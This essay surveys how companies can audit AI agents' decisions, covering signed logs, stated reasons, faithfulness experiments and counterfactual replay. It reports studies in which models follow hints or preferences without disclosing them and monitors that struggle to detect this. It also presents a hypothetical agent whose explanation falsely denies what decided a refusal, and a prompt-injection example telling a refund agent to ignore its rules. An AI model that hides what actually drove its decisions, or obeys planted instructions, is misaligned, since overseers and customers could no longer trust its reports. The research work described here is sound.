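A manager who controls the whole log could also recompute every later hash. Signatures make this harder because only the holder of a private key can produce them. The recording software signs each entry with that key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Nian and colleagues therefore rank protection on four levels: none, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained and signed.

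A retailer that holds the signing key can alter even signed records and sign them again. Sharif recommends that software independent of the agent write and sign the entries, and that someone other than the agent's operator, such as an outside auditor, control an append-only copy.

The chain is also vulnerable to deletion, because it still verifies if someone cuts off the last few entries. Sharif's format guards against this by ending each session with a count of its records and a hash that covers all of them. But each session begins a new chain, so someone could remove a whole session without breaking any link. The retailer would notice only if another party held a list of the session hashes.

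Hashes and signatures also can't make an entry accurate, and adding them later doesn't repair an old log. Nian and colleagues observe that a signature added in October cannot show that nobody edited the January entries before then.

### Proposed formats

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a record of a model's history, from the choice of a base model through training, evaluation and deployment to later changes in its settings. Their example is a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank needs to know which version was live that day, which prompt template it used and who had approved it, but this information is often scattered across configuration files and email threads. Their design records a manager's approval, or a waiver of a standard control, in the same chain as the technical events,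 along with the manager's name, the reason and any conditions.

This kind of trail is useful for explaining drift. If the refund agent's approval rate jumps on 3 March, the trail can show that somebody changed the prompt on 2 March and who authorised the change. The trail gives much less detail about an individual refund. Nian and colleagues note that its event types do not include tool calls, retries or delegation to other agents, so the retailer would need both kinds of record. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library to demonstrate the design, but left studies of how auditors use such trails to future work.

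Sharif's format does cover individual runs. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. The IETF has not adopted the draft, and it expires in February 2027 unless renewed. Sharif claims that it meets the record-keeping requirements of the EU AI Act, but it still gives August 2026 as the start of the duties for high-risk systems, even though the Omnibus had already postponed them.

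The draft has twelve mandatory fields, including the agent's identity and software version, the type of action, its outcome, and whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action. An entry written after a payment can't prove that any check took place beforehand, so for high-risk systems the draft requires one entry before money moves, with another expected afterwards.

Even so, a company could fill in every mandatory field and still be unable to check the 200-euro rule. The draft stores tool arguments only as a hash, so the amount isn't readable. When the agent escalates a case, the entry must name the person or system it turned to, but no mandatory field holds the answer. In Sharif's worked example, a payment agent transfers 500 pounds, and the amount is visible only because the example uses an optional field for estimated cost. The name of the underlying model is optional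 too, so if a provider replaced the model but kept the agent's version number, the log would not show the change.

Many companies already collect operational data through OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard whose conventions for agents represent model calls and tool calls as linked, timed steps. It gives engineers a common vocabulary for finding slow or failing steps, but it does not define a tamper-evident store. Companies also often keep only a sample of the data to save money, so the disputed refund may be missing. Nian and colleagues object more broadly to relying on such tools, which they call observability tools, because a dashboard that records prompts and tool names can still lack approvals, the identity of whoever started the task and any protection against edits. These are gaps in what companies collect and how they store it, and a company could fill them by adding its own fields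 and sending the data to a signed log.

### Whether agents are auditable now, and at what cost

Nian and colleagues support their position with evidence from before an agent is in use, while it runs and after something has gone wrong. For the first stage, they used the scanner described in *Agent Audit* (2026), which inspects an agent's Python code and configuration without running it. In six well-known open-source projects, the scanner reported 617 security problems and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it.

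These figures measure security, not auditability. An insecure system may be unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but that argument is plausible rather than direct, since a project could check its inputs badly and log them well. The count is also uncertain, because only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When Nian and colleagues scanned a separate project, the personal assistant OpenClaw, automated triage dismissed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives. The six projects are mostly research systems and coding agents, so they are weak evidence about what a retailer would buy from a vendor.

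The evidence on delay is more direct. Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools, checks each tool call against the company's policies, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person, and writes a signed, hash-chained entry. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so no customer would notice the difference. Sharif estimates that hashing and signing alone take about 2 milliseconds per record, although a timestamp from an outside authority would add 50 to 200 milliseconds.

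Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). If the refund agent makes four tool calls per request, it makes 8,000 a week. At the same error rate, Aegis would interrupt about 96 harmless calls a week, and someone would have to review them. A company that only wanted records could avoid these interruptions by logging every call and letting it through.

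Nian and colleagues developed all the tools in these tests themselves and acknowledge that they have not fully audited any system. Their results make it plausible that a company can afford to keep a good record, but whether auditors reach better verdicts with one remains untested.

### Missing and divided records

People often copy text out of the system that produced it. When an employee pastes an agent's answer into an email, for example, the email doesn't include the log. If several agents contributed to the answer, nobody can tell from the email which one wrote a false sentence.

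Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose a way to recover some of this information. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts the probabilities with which it chooses words. Readers don't notice the shift, but an auditor who holds all the keys can slide a window along the text, calculate which key best fits each stretch and mark where that key changes. In tests with teams of four to six agents, the method assigned between 82% and 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent.

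A harder test on other data removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed runs and measured how often an auditor could identify the agent that had caused the failure. The auditor was right in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. These results are not comparable with the 87%, which measured how often the author was identified, but they are still low, since a random guess among five agents would be right 20% of the time. The method also works only if every company involved has given its agents keys in advance, and it identifies which agent wrote a text, not which one made a payment or gave an approval.

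A complete record can also be divided between companies. The retailer has the customer's messages, the vendor has the agent's prompts, the model's provider can decrypt reasoning that neither of them can read, and the payment service knows whether the money arrived. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each company publish signed pointers to its entries, with a hash and a few harmless details such as the model's version. The retailer can store the vendor's pointer next to its own entry. If a dispute reaches a court, the vendor can disclose the full entry and the court can check it against the hash.

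The pointer does not oblige the vendor to disclose anything, so the retailer would still need a contract or law that does. Nian and colleagues list how to audit such partial records jointly as an open problem. In the meantime, they propose that vendors publish an "Auditability Card" with answers to six questions, one for each dimension and one about what happens when logs are missing. A retailer could ask for the card before buying the agent.

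Some violations can be detected only by combining records that are kept separately. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank with an advisory agent and a trading agent that must not share information about pending deals. The advisory agent reads about a deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, and an auditor with only one agent's log would find nothing wrong.

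### Personal data and storage

A company that keeps detailed logs to protect people from bad decisions also puts their privacy at risk. A log of refunds contains customers' messages, addresses, purchases and sometimes their reasons for returning a product, which can be medical or otherwise private. A hiring agent's log contains applicants' entire work histories.

Sharif proposes that the log store hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the raw data. If the company needs the originals, it keeps them in a separate system with restricted access. An auditor can then hash an original and compare the result with the log to confirm that nobody has altered it. When a customer uses her right under the GDPR to have data erased, the company replaces the log entry with a "tombstone", which keeps the entry's position and hash and records the reason for deletion.

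This reduces the privacy problem but weakens the audit. Once the company has erased the original, the hash can confirm that someone else's copy is authentic, but nobody can reconstruct the content from it. The account note in the grinder case would be gone, and nobody could discover its influence on the refusal. Hashing also doesn't always hide the data. If the hashed text were just an amount between one cent and 200 euros, anyone could hash all 20,000 possibilities and find the match. Under the draft itself, companies are to treat hashed personal data as subject to erasure requests.

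Employees have an interest here too, because the log contains their approvals and overrides. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using audit trails to justify surveillance of workers, and recommend that companies also log who reads the log. Nian and colleagues mention redaction and encryption as possible remedies, but don't establish how much a company can remove before the record becomes inadequate for an audit.

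Storage is a weaker objection. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day would need between 3.6 and 7.2 gigabytes a year. If the refund agent writes ten records per request, it would produce 20,000 records a week, which would need only one or two gigabytes a year. Full prompts and documents take more space, but a refund desk can still store them cheaply. Reading the records is harder than storing them. A busy system can generate millions, and Ojewale and colleagues accept that accountability then depends on software that can summarise them and find the anomalies.

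### Permitted actions with forbidden reasons

The most serious problem for this view is that an agent can take a permitted action for a forbidden reason. Suppose the retailer lets its agent decide whether to grant goodwill refunds after the 30-day window, but forbids it to consider a customer's nationality. A customer with a Polish name asks for a refund on day 35, and the agent refuses, as it is allowed to do. The log accurately records her message, the order, the policy and the refusal, but it doesn't show whether the agent refused because of her name.

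This follows from how *Auditable Agents* defines a good record. Record fidelity counts the fields needed to reconstruct an action's externally meaningful effect, and a name's influence on a decision is not such an effect. The ban on considering nationality is also not a structural policy, and Nian and colleagues say that their framework does not cover such rules. Ojewale and colleagues similarly concede that audit trails provide traceability "but not causal explanation".

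A defender of records can reply that the pattern would appear across many cases. If the agent grants goodwill refunds to 40% of customers with German names and 15% of those with Polish names, the retailer has reason to investigate. This is a good reply when there are enough cases, but the log must include readable names, which Sharif's format would remove. A difference in rates could also have an innocent cause, such as one group asking for refunds later than the other.

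Another reply is to build the system so that the log contains the real reason. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a design in which agents can only propose actions, and a central component checks each proposal against fixed rules. Suppose two agents share a budget of 100,000 dollars, and one proposes to spend 45,000 and the other 60,000. Either proposal fits the budget alone, but together they exceed it. The central component accepts the first, refuses the second and logs the rule it would have broken. Because fixed code made that decision, the logged reason is also the cause. Sterling proves that every decision of the central component produces exactly one log entry, even if an agent makes a mistaken or malicious proposal. The proof does not show that the rules are good, and the system would enforce a badly written rule as written.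 It also does not show that the surrounding software accurately records information from outside.

Because the component checks only whether a proposal breaks a rule, applying this design to the refund desk would explain why the system held the 260-euro payment, but not why the language model proposed to refuse the customer on day 35.

Whether a complete record of actions is enough depends on how much discretion the agent has. If an invoice agent may pay only when the invoice matches a purchase order and a delivery note, an auditor can work out the correct decision from the record and compare it with what the agent did, so the agent's reasons hardly matter. But when a hiring agent ranks 300 applicants on overall suitability, the auditor has no correct ranking to check against, and a complete log of the agent's actions would be consistent with both a fair process and a discriminatory one.

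## The view that agents should state their reasons

A manager who doubts a recruiter's ranking of 300 applicants can ask why the fourth came ahead of the fifth. Supporters of stated reasons think companies should ask agents the same kind of question. An agent built on a language model already works in words, so it can write down which goal it was pursuing, what evidence it relied on and which alternatives it rejected. Auditors and customers can read the answer without special tools.

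Stated reasons add most to a log of actions when they include the alternatives the agent rejected, because the log has no entry for something the agent decided not to do. Suppose an invoice agent holds a payment of 9,000 euros, and the log shows only the hold. The finance staff will know whom to phone if the agent also writes that the supplier's bank details have changed since the last invoice, and that it considered paying into the old account but couldn't confirm that the account was still open. They can use the reason as a lead even if it is incomplete.

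### What current guidance recommends

Under the auditability principle of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, developers should log an agent's reasoning traces along with its inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes. Reasoning traces cover how the agent divided its goal into smaller ones, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. Users should also get an interface for inspecting what the agent did on their behalf.

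*Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, uses four tiers to specify more precisely when written reasons are worth having. At Tier 0, a company keeps almost no records and relies on human review because it is more concerned about leaks than about being able to audit decisions. At Tier 1, it records enough to reconstruct what happened but not why. Tier 2, which FINOS recommends for customer-facing decisions, adds reasoning that the agent generates and the company logs before each tool call, with confidence scores and alternatives where feasible. Tier 3, for high-risk transactions and fully autonomous systems, adds the full context of each decision, tamper-evident logs and real-time monitoring.

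The refund agent would belong in Tier 2 and a trading agent in Tier 3. FINOS also says that Tiers 0 and 1 don't meet the requirements of Article 12 of the EU AI Act for high-risk systems. That seems stricter than the article itself, which requires a system to record events but doesn't mention reasons.

FINOS warns that capturing detailed reasoning significantly increases costs, because providers charge for every token a model generates. This applies mainly to agents that would not otherwise write out their reasoning. Many current models already do so before they act, and their customers pay for that text whether or not they see it.

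### Three kinds of stated reason

People use "the agent's explanation" to mean three different texts. In the grinder case, where the account note about two earlier refunds was the deciding factor, the agent could have produced all of the following statements.

| Statement | Example | What an auditor can learn from it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the action | "Delivered 41 days ago. Policy allows 30. Could offer store credit, but the policy doesn't provide for it. Refuse." | The agent had written down the delivery date, the policy and one alternative before it refused | Whether these points decided the case, or something the agent didn't mention |
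| Reason code chosen with the action | WINDOW_CLOSED, returns policy 9 | The ground the agent gave, in a form that a program can compare with the delivery date | Whether this was the real ground or the nearest one on the list |
| Account requested afterwards | "We refused because the 30-day window had closed. Your earlier refunds played no part." | What the company told the customer | How the agent reached its decision |

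The first two statements omit the note. The account requested afterwards is worse because it denies the note's influence, and the customer cannot tell that this is false.

Much of the difference comes from when the agent states its reasons. A language model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. Reasoning written before a tool call can therefore affect the call, while an account written the next day cannot. The order of fields within a tool call matters for the same reason. A reason code that the agent has to fill in before the "approve" or "refuse" field is part of the model's input when it decides, but if the code comes second, the agent is choosing a reason for a decision it has already made.

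Even reasoning that an agent writes before making a decision may have little effect on it. In *Project Ariadne* (2026), researchers altered an agent's reasoning partway through and let it continue. In one case they forced the agent to start from the premise that humans are not causing climate change. Its final answer was nearly the same as before, with a similarity score of 0.97, and the paper concludes that the reasoning served as justification after the fact. That conclusion is a little too strong for one case, because a model that discards a false premise is behaving sensibly. But the result shows that an agent can reach its conclusion despite its written reasoning.

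Reason codes are less expressive but easier to use. A program can count them, check each one against the order record and show whether their frequencies change from month to month. However, the agent can only report reasons that are on the list. If the retailer's list has no code for "earlier refunds", even an agent that reasons honestly cannot report that reason and will choose another code. The US warning to creditors about sample forms applies here too.

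An explanation requested after a decision also depends on how the question is worded. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), a language model acting as an energy-grid analyst explains the choices of a separate agent. The prompt tells it to explain why the agent chose an action, which presupposes that the action was right, and to focus on practical implications instead of the mathematics, which discourages it from checking the figures. The paper suggests asking whether the action was consistent with the observed state, but does not test that wording. A retailer could similarly ask "Did this refusal comply with the policy?" before asking for an explanation.

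Researchers have also had trouble grading such accounts. Evaluators in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) rated whether an account matched a structured report of the agent's run and whether it covered everything essential. An account of the grinder refusal could match the report and still give the wrong cause, since the report would contain both the delivery date and the policy. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) notes that earlier work relied on approximate references, such as human studies or ratings from another language model. It instead uses model checking to calculate exact results from a formal model of the agent's environment. A refund desk has no formal model of what customers write, but a program could check claims about dates and amounts just as exactly.

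### The hint experiment

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it includes what caused the decision. A model's output doesn't directly show the cause, so researchers introduce a known one and check whether the model's explanation includes it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The model first answers a question without a hint and chooses, say, B. It then gets the same question with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, Young counts it as influenced by the hint. If it stays with B or moves to D, he excludes the case. Another language model then judges whether the reasoning in the remaining cases acknowledges the hint.

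faithfulness rate = influenced cases whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced cases

If the hint changed 40 answers and the reasoning acknowledged it in 10 of them, the rate would be 25%.

Young recounts that in 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that cues such as a supposed expert's suggestion shifted models' answers on hard reasoning tasks without appearing in their written reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested six kinds of hint and reported that, when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Companies have since moved to newer models, so these figures are poor estimates for an agent bought today.

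Young's own rates were higher. Over 10,276 cases in which a hint influenced the answer, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not do consistently better. DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 39% in Anthropic's study, scored 74.8% here. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

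The measured rate also depends on the judge. Young's main figures rely on Claude Sonnet 4's judgments. A second procedure, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For hints that cited a professor, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%. A vendor's claim that its agent's reasoning is "90% faithful" would therefore mean very little unless the vendor also disclosed the hints and the judge it used.

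The differences between hints are more useful to a company than the average rate of acknowledgement. When a hint influenced their answer, models acknowledged it 79.4% of the time if it concerned unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of the time if it was a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. Business agents often encounter the second kind of hint. For example, a refund agent that reads its own previous refusal of the same customer may repeat it and cite only the returns policy as its reason.

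### Influences that arrive through tools

In most hint experiments, the hint is in the user's message, but the note in the grinder case came from the customer database through a tool call. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hint's location matters. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, together with evidence of the user's own leanings. The same wording appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

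The researchers then counted two things: how often the answer followed the preference, and how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it. A passing mention of the preference was not enough. From these counts they calculated:

unverbalised adoption = cue-following rate × (1 − verbalised commitment rate)

If 50 of 100 answers follow the preference, and the decision to follow it appears in the reasoning for 20 of those 50, the cue-following rate is 0.5 and the verbalised commitment rate is 0.4. Unverbalised adoption is 0.3, because the other 30 answers match the preference but no decision to follow it appears in their reasoning.

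All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user, with gaps in the verbalised commitment rate ranging from 0.08 to 0.77. Models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. A real agent gets much of its information in this form, and the Singapore Consensus specifically calls for traces that show how retrieved information influenced a decision.

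Gema and colleagues tried a system prompt that told models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and state how it had shaped the answer. The prompt narrowed the gap in unverbalised adoption between tools and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message. Telling models that a monitor would review their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap either. Longer reasoning helped OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models but made no clear difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

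The experiment is limited evidence about business agents. The researchers wrote the tool calls themselves, so the models never chose what to look up, and the questions concerned opinions, not refunds or invoices. Some answers may also have matched the preference by coincidence. Gema and colleagues reduced this risk by using only cases where the model gave no committed answer without the cue, but they could not rule it out. If cues from tools are weaker, a larger share of the matches would be coincidental, and part of the gap would not reflect unfaithful reasoning.

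Their test of a monitor avoids some of these difficulties because it measures whether the reasoning helps the monitor detect tailored answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna scored transcripts for signs that the assistant had tailored its answer. It ranked a random transcript with tailoring above a random one without it 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing it the reasoning as well as the answer added one to two percentage points when the preference came from the user, but produced no detectable improvement when the preference came from a tool.

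Newer models may not be easier to check in this way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What reaches the customer

The refused customer sees the agent's message but not its reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, used the multiple-choice experiment to compare the two. Of 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint, 55.4% had words related to the hint in the reasoning but not in the answer, 32.4% had them in both, and 11.8% had them in neither. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b referred to the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time, but in none of its 819 answers.

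These figures come from matching keywords such as "source" and "consistent", which can appear in reasoning unrelated to a hint. The models were also told only to select an answer, so leaving out an explanation was not a refusal to give one. Even so, a retailer that stores only the messages its agent sends would lose most of what the agent wrote about what influenced it.

### Access to the reasoning

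Many companies cannot store the full reasoning, because their provider doesn't release it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its Claude models, states that customers never receive the raw reasoning. They can receive a summary written by a different model. On newer models the summary is off by default, so a company that hasn't changed the setting pays for all the reasoning but gets only an empty field and an encrypted copy it cannot read.

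OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, describes similar terms. Developers receive a summary only if they ask for one, and some customers may have to verify their organisation first. Terms can also depend on the reseller. AWS's *Extended thinking*, which covers the older Claude 4 models, tells customers who want the full text to contact their account team.

Summarising an agent's reasoning can also lose the real cause of a decision. The refund agent's reasoning might mention the two earlier refunds in one line out of 80, and the summarising model might leave that line out. The experiments by Young and by Gema and colleagues do not measure this loss, because they used open-weight models with visible reasoning. Outside researchers cannot repeat those experiments on the raw reasoning of a model whose provider hides it.

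FINOS acknowledges that a company cannot fully reach Tier 3 of its control if the provider hides the model's reasoning, and says the company should document that limitation. Tier 3 is the most demanding tier and is intended for the riskiest uses. FINOS gives OpenAI's older o1 models as its example, but the limitation also applies to Claude under Anthropic's current terms. Companies that rely on these hosted models could switch to an open-weight model such as gpt-oss, but they might have to accept a less capable agent. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that gpt-oss returns its raw reasoning.

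Reason codes and short written justifications don't depend on the provider in this way, because the agent produces them as ordinary output. However, on several current Claude models, Anthropic may refuse a request that tries to extract the model's internal reasoning in its reply. The retailer should therefore ask the agent which policy clause and facts support its decision to refuse, rather than ask it to reproduce its thoughts.

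### Stated reasons as commitments

Defenders of stated reasons can accept most of this evidence and still want agents to give reasons. They argue that a stated reason can be useful in an audit even if it doesn't faithfully describe how the model works, because people can compare it with the facts, the agent's actions and its other decisions.

The retailer's agent may grant goodwill refunds after day 30, and the log alone couldn't show whether a customer's Polish name had counted against her when it refused one. If the agent must give a reason for refusing, an employee can check that reason without knowing how the model works. For example, the agent might write that the product shows signs of use. If the photographs show an unopened box, the reason is false, and the retailer knows that something else produced the refusal. If the product is slightly worn, the employee can look for customers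 who returned equally worn products and got refunds. If there are 20 of them, wear cannot be the whole explanation.

The reason also helps the customer contest a refusal. If the agent tells her that delivery was 41 days ago and she has a receipt from last week, she knows to dispute the date, which she would not know from a refusal alone.

Discrepancies within the agent's own text are also evidence. If its reasoning refers to an earlier refusal but its message to the customer cites only the returns policy, an auditor has a reason to open the case. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that written reasoning can remain highly informative for monitoring even when it isn't fully faithful. Results from Gema and colleagues modestly support this. Adding the reasoning improved detection by two to three percentage points with a weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, whether the preference came from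 the user or a tool. With the stronger monitor, the gain disappeared when the preference came from a tool.

Stating a reason commits an agent to more when the reason is specific enough to check. An employee can check a reason like "signs of use in photograph 2", but a hiring agent that writes "stronger overall fit" has committed itself to almost nothing. Companies can get more specific reasons by requiring each one to cite an item in the record and rejecting decisions whose reasons cite none.

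A stated reason can pass every comparison and still be wrong about the cause. In the grinder case, only the reruns revealed the account note's role.

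## The view that explanations must be tested on the system itself

Some researchers think that every claim about why an agent acted needs a test like the one in the grinder case, in which staff reran the agent without the account note to see whether the decision changed.

The claim that the note caused the refusal means that the agent would have decided differently without it. A record can't show this because it contains only what happened. The agent's stated reason is also an output of the model, so someone would have to establish what caused it too. The remaining options are to change something and observe the result, or to measure what goes on inside the model. The EU Court of Justice suggested an explanation of the first kind in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

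*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) shows how someone reading a log can blame the wrong step. In its example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the payment tool and writes a confirmation. A reader might blame the payment call, but that call only carried out a decision the agent had already made. Asking another language model to read the transcript and name the faulty step doesn't work well either. Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14% on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs, although newer models may do better.

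### Scoring each input

Attribution methods give each input a score for how much it contributed to an output. The best known use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the participants. Here the participants are the model's input features. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, give the formula:

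φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of d features, S is any subset that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The last bracket is the change from adding feature i. The fraction weights these changes so that every order of adding the features counts equally.

Suppose a lender's model scores an applicant from her income and her missed payments. The average score is 50. With only her income known, the expected score is 60. With only her missed payments known, it is 30, and with both it is 34. There are two possible orders, so each change has a weight of one half:

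φ(income) = ½(60 − 50) + ½(34 − 30) = 7

φ(missed payments) = ½(30 − 50) + ½(34 − 60) = −23

The two values add up to −16, the gap between her score and the average. The lender can name missed payments as the main reason for refusing her.

The calculation requires someone to choose what value to give the model for a feature that is supposed to be unknown. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compare eight ways of doing this, such as using zero, the average, or values from similar applicants, and these can produce different scores. The number of feature subsets to evaluate also doubles with every added feature. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so programs such as SHAP estimate the result from a sample.

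Chaduvula and colleagues measured how stable such scores are. They trained two models to recognise IT jobs in online job postings, altered the inputs slightly and checked whether the features kept the same order of importance. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays identical, was 0.86 for a simple model based on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network. Stability is only a minimum requirement, because a method can give the same wrong answer every time.

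Large attribution scores can also fail to identify the decisions that matter. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an audit tool for hiring software that uses additive attribution to explain decisions. The size of the scores did not identify which decisions had been changed, so the tool instead alters features that stand in for protected characteristics and checks the effect on the decision.

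### Why a trajectory is harder to score

A credit score has a fixed list of inputs, and an analyst can blank out one and leave the others alone. In an agent's forty-step run, however, each step depends on the earlier ones. If the refund agent had never opened the customer's account at step 3, it couldn't have read the note at step 4, so deleting step 3 and keeping step 4 produces a history that could not have occurred. Forty steps also have 2⁴⁰ subsets, or about 1.1 trillion.

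Scoring the tools instead of the steps is one way to reduce the problem. *AgentSHAP* (2025) runs an agent with different subsets of its tools and compares each response with the original one. With eight tools, sampling reduces the number of evaluations from 256 to 130. The method could show that the refund agent relies on the order database, but not which entry mattered. The comparison also measures how similar the responses are in meaning, and an approval and a refusal for the same grinder could score as quite similar.

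Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, score what the agent read. They reveal the recorded history to the model one part at a time and calculate how much each part raises the probability of the action the agent eventually took:

gᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁)

Here a is the action and C₁ to Cᵢ are the parts revealed so far. They remove individual sentences from the highest-scoring parts and recalculate. In one example, a customer asks about a delayed parcel and the agent pays a refund, because its memory contains high ratings for earlier refunds.

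The top-ranked sentence was, 94% of the time, one that human annotators had also chosen. But the researchers constructed only eight cases, and the annotators were judging which sentences had most likely contributed, so agreement with them shows that an explanation is plausible but not that it is true. The method also needs the model's output probabilities, which Qian and colleagues computed with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model.

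### Counterfactual replay

Replay avoids impossible histories because the agent makes all its later decisions again. It has four steps:

1. Restore the agent's recorded state just before the element under test comes in, with the same instructions, tools, messages and tool results.
2. Change that element and nothing else.
3. Let the agent continue from there many times, using simulated tools so that it doesn't pay anyone.
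4. Do the same without the change, and compare the two flip rates, meaning the share of reruns whose decision differs from the recorded one.

Suppose the retailer suspects that angry wording affects its refund agent. Staff take 500 recorded cases, rewrite each complaint in neutral language without changing the facts, and rerun each case once. The decision flips in 45 cases, or 9%. When they rerun the same cases unchanged, it flips in ten, or 2%. The wording therefore accounts for about 7 of the 9 percentage points. Treating the two sets of reruns as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 10 points. With only 100 cases, the same percentages would mean nine flips against two, which is weak evidence.

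Staff should count refusals that became approvals separately from approvals that became refusals, because a flip rate doesn't show who benefits from the wording. The rate also describes the agent in general, so to explain one customer's refusal, staff have to rerun her case many times. If the agent refuses her grinder refund in 97 of 100 unchanged reruns but in only 4 of 100 without the account note, the note made the difference.

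*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why these tests need unchanged reruns for comparison. Its agents played Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify hidden opponents and vote them out. The researchers saved 30 games at the start of each day, rewrote one player's speech in simpler, neutral or richer language, and replayed the day. Replaying without any rewriting changed 14.2% of the other players' votes. Simpler language changed about 16.3%, so nearly all of that change was ordinary variation between runs. The share of votes changed was about 4 percentage points higher with simpler or richer language than with a neutral paraphrase, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the 15 comparisons in the analysis.

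It is also difficult to change the wording of a message without changing its meaning. In a second experiment, on politeness, two researchers checked 49 rewrites. Both judged that the meaning had survived in 63% of them, but in only one of the 13 that made a remark indirect, although they often disagreed about whether it had survived. Someone who tones down an angry complaint could easily drop the fact that the grinder was smoking, whereas deleting an account note is less likely to change anything else.

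The result also depends on what staff compare. Khatchadourian (2026) reports in *Replayable Financial Agents* that one agent configuration repeated its decision across all trials in 84% of cases but repeated the order of its tool calls in only 26%. The order matters to an auditor who wants to know whether the agent checks the policy before paying, but not to one who wants to know why it refused a refund.

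### Finding the responsible step

Replay can also show which of the agent's decisions led to a bad outcome. Shah has the agent make one decision again, with nothing else changed, and then continue to the end. Redoing an early decision also gives the agent another chance at every later one, so even an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step where redoing the decision still changes the outcome by more than chance.

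Some failures happen only when the agent makes two mistakes. Suppose it wrongly pays a refund only if it misreads the delivery date and also ignores a later warning from the order database. Correcting either mistake prevents the payment, so testing them one at a time makes each look fully responsible. Shapley values divide the responsibility between them. In an artificial process that Shah built to fail this way, the two faulty steps scored 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step scored about 0. These tests show that the calculation works when the answer is known, but they don't cover real tools with side effects, such as payment services.

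*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step with corrections written by a language model, and these corrections may also suggest how to fix the fault. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) tests retrieved information in the same way, by deleting one of the ten documents that a search returned and replaying the run from there. A document's usefulness on its own did not predict its causal effect on the run, so an auditor who picks the most relevant-looking document in a trace may pick the wrong one.

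These tests take a lot of computing. Testing ten elements of a single refund case with 100 reruns each, plus 100 unchanged reruns, takes 1,100 runs, which is more than half the agent's weekly workload. The retailer could replay disputed cases and a regular sample, but probably not every refusal.

### What a company must have stored

To restore the agent to its earlier state, the retailer needs the exact instructions and tool descriptions, every message and tool result in full, the agent's memory, the model's version and settings, and the date and time given to the agent. A log in Sharif's format, which keeps only hashes of inputs and outputs, would not be enough without the separate store of originals.

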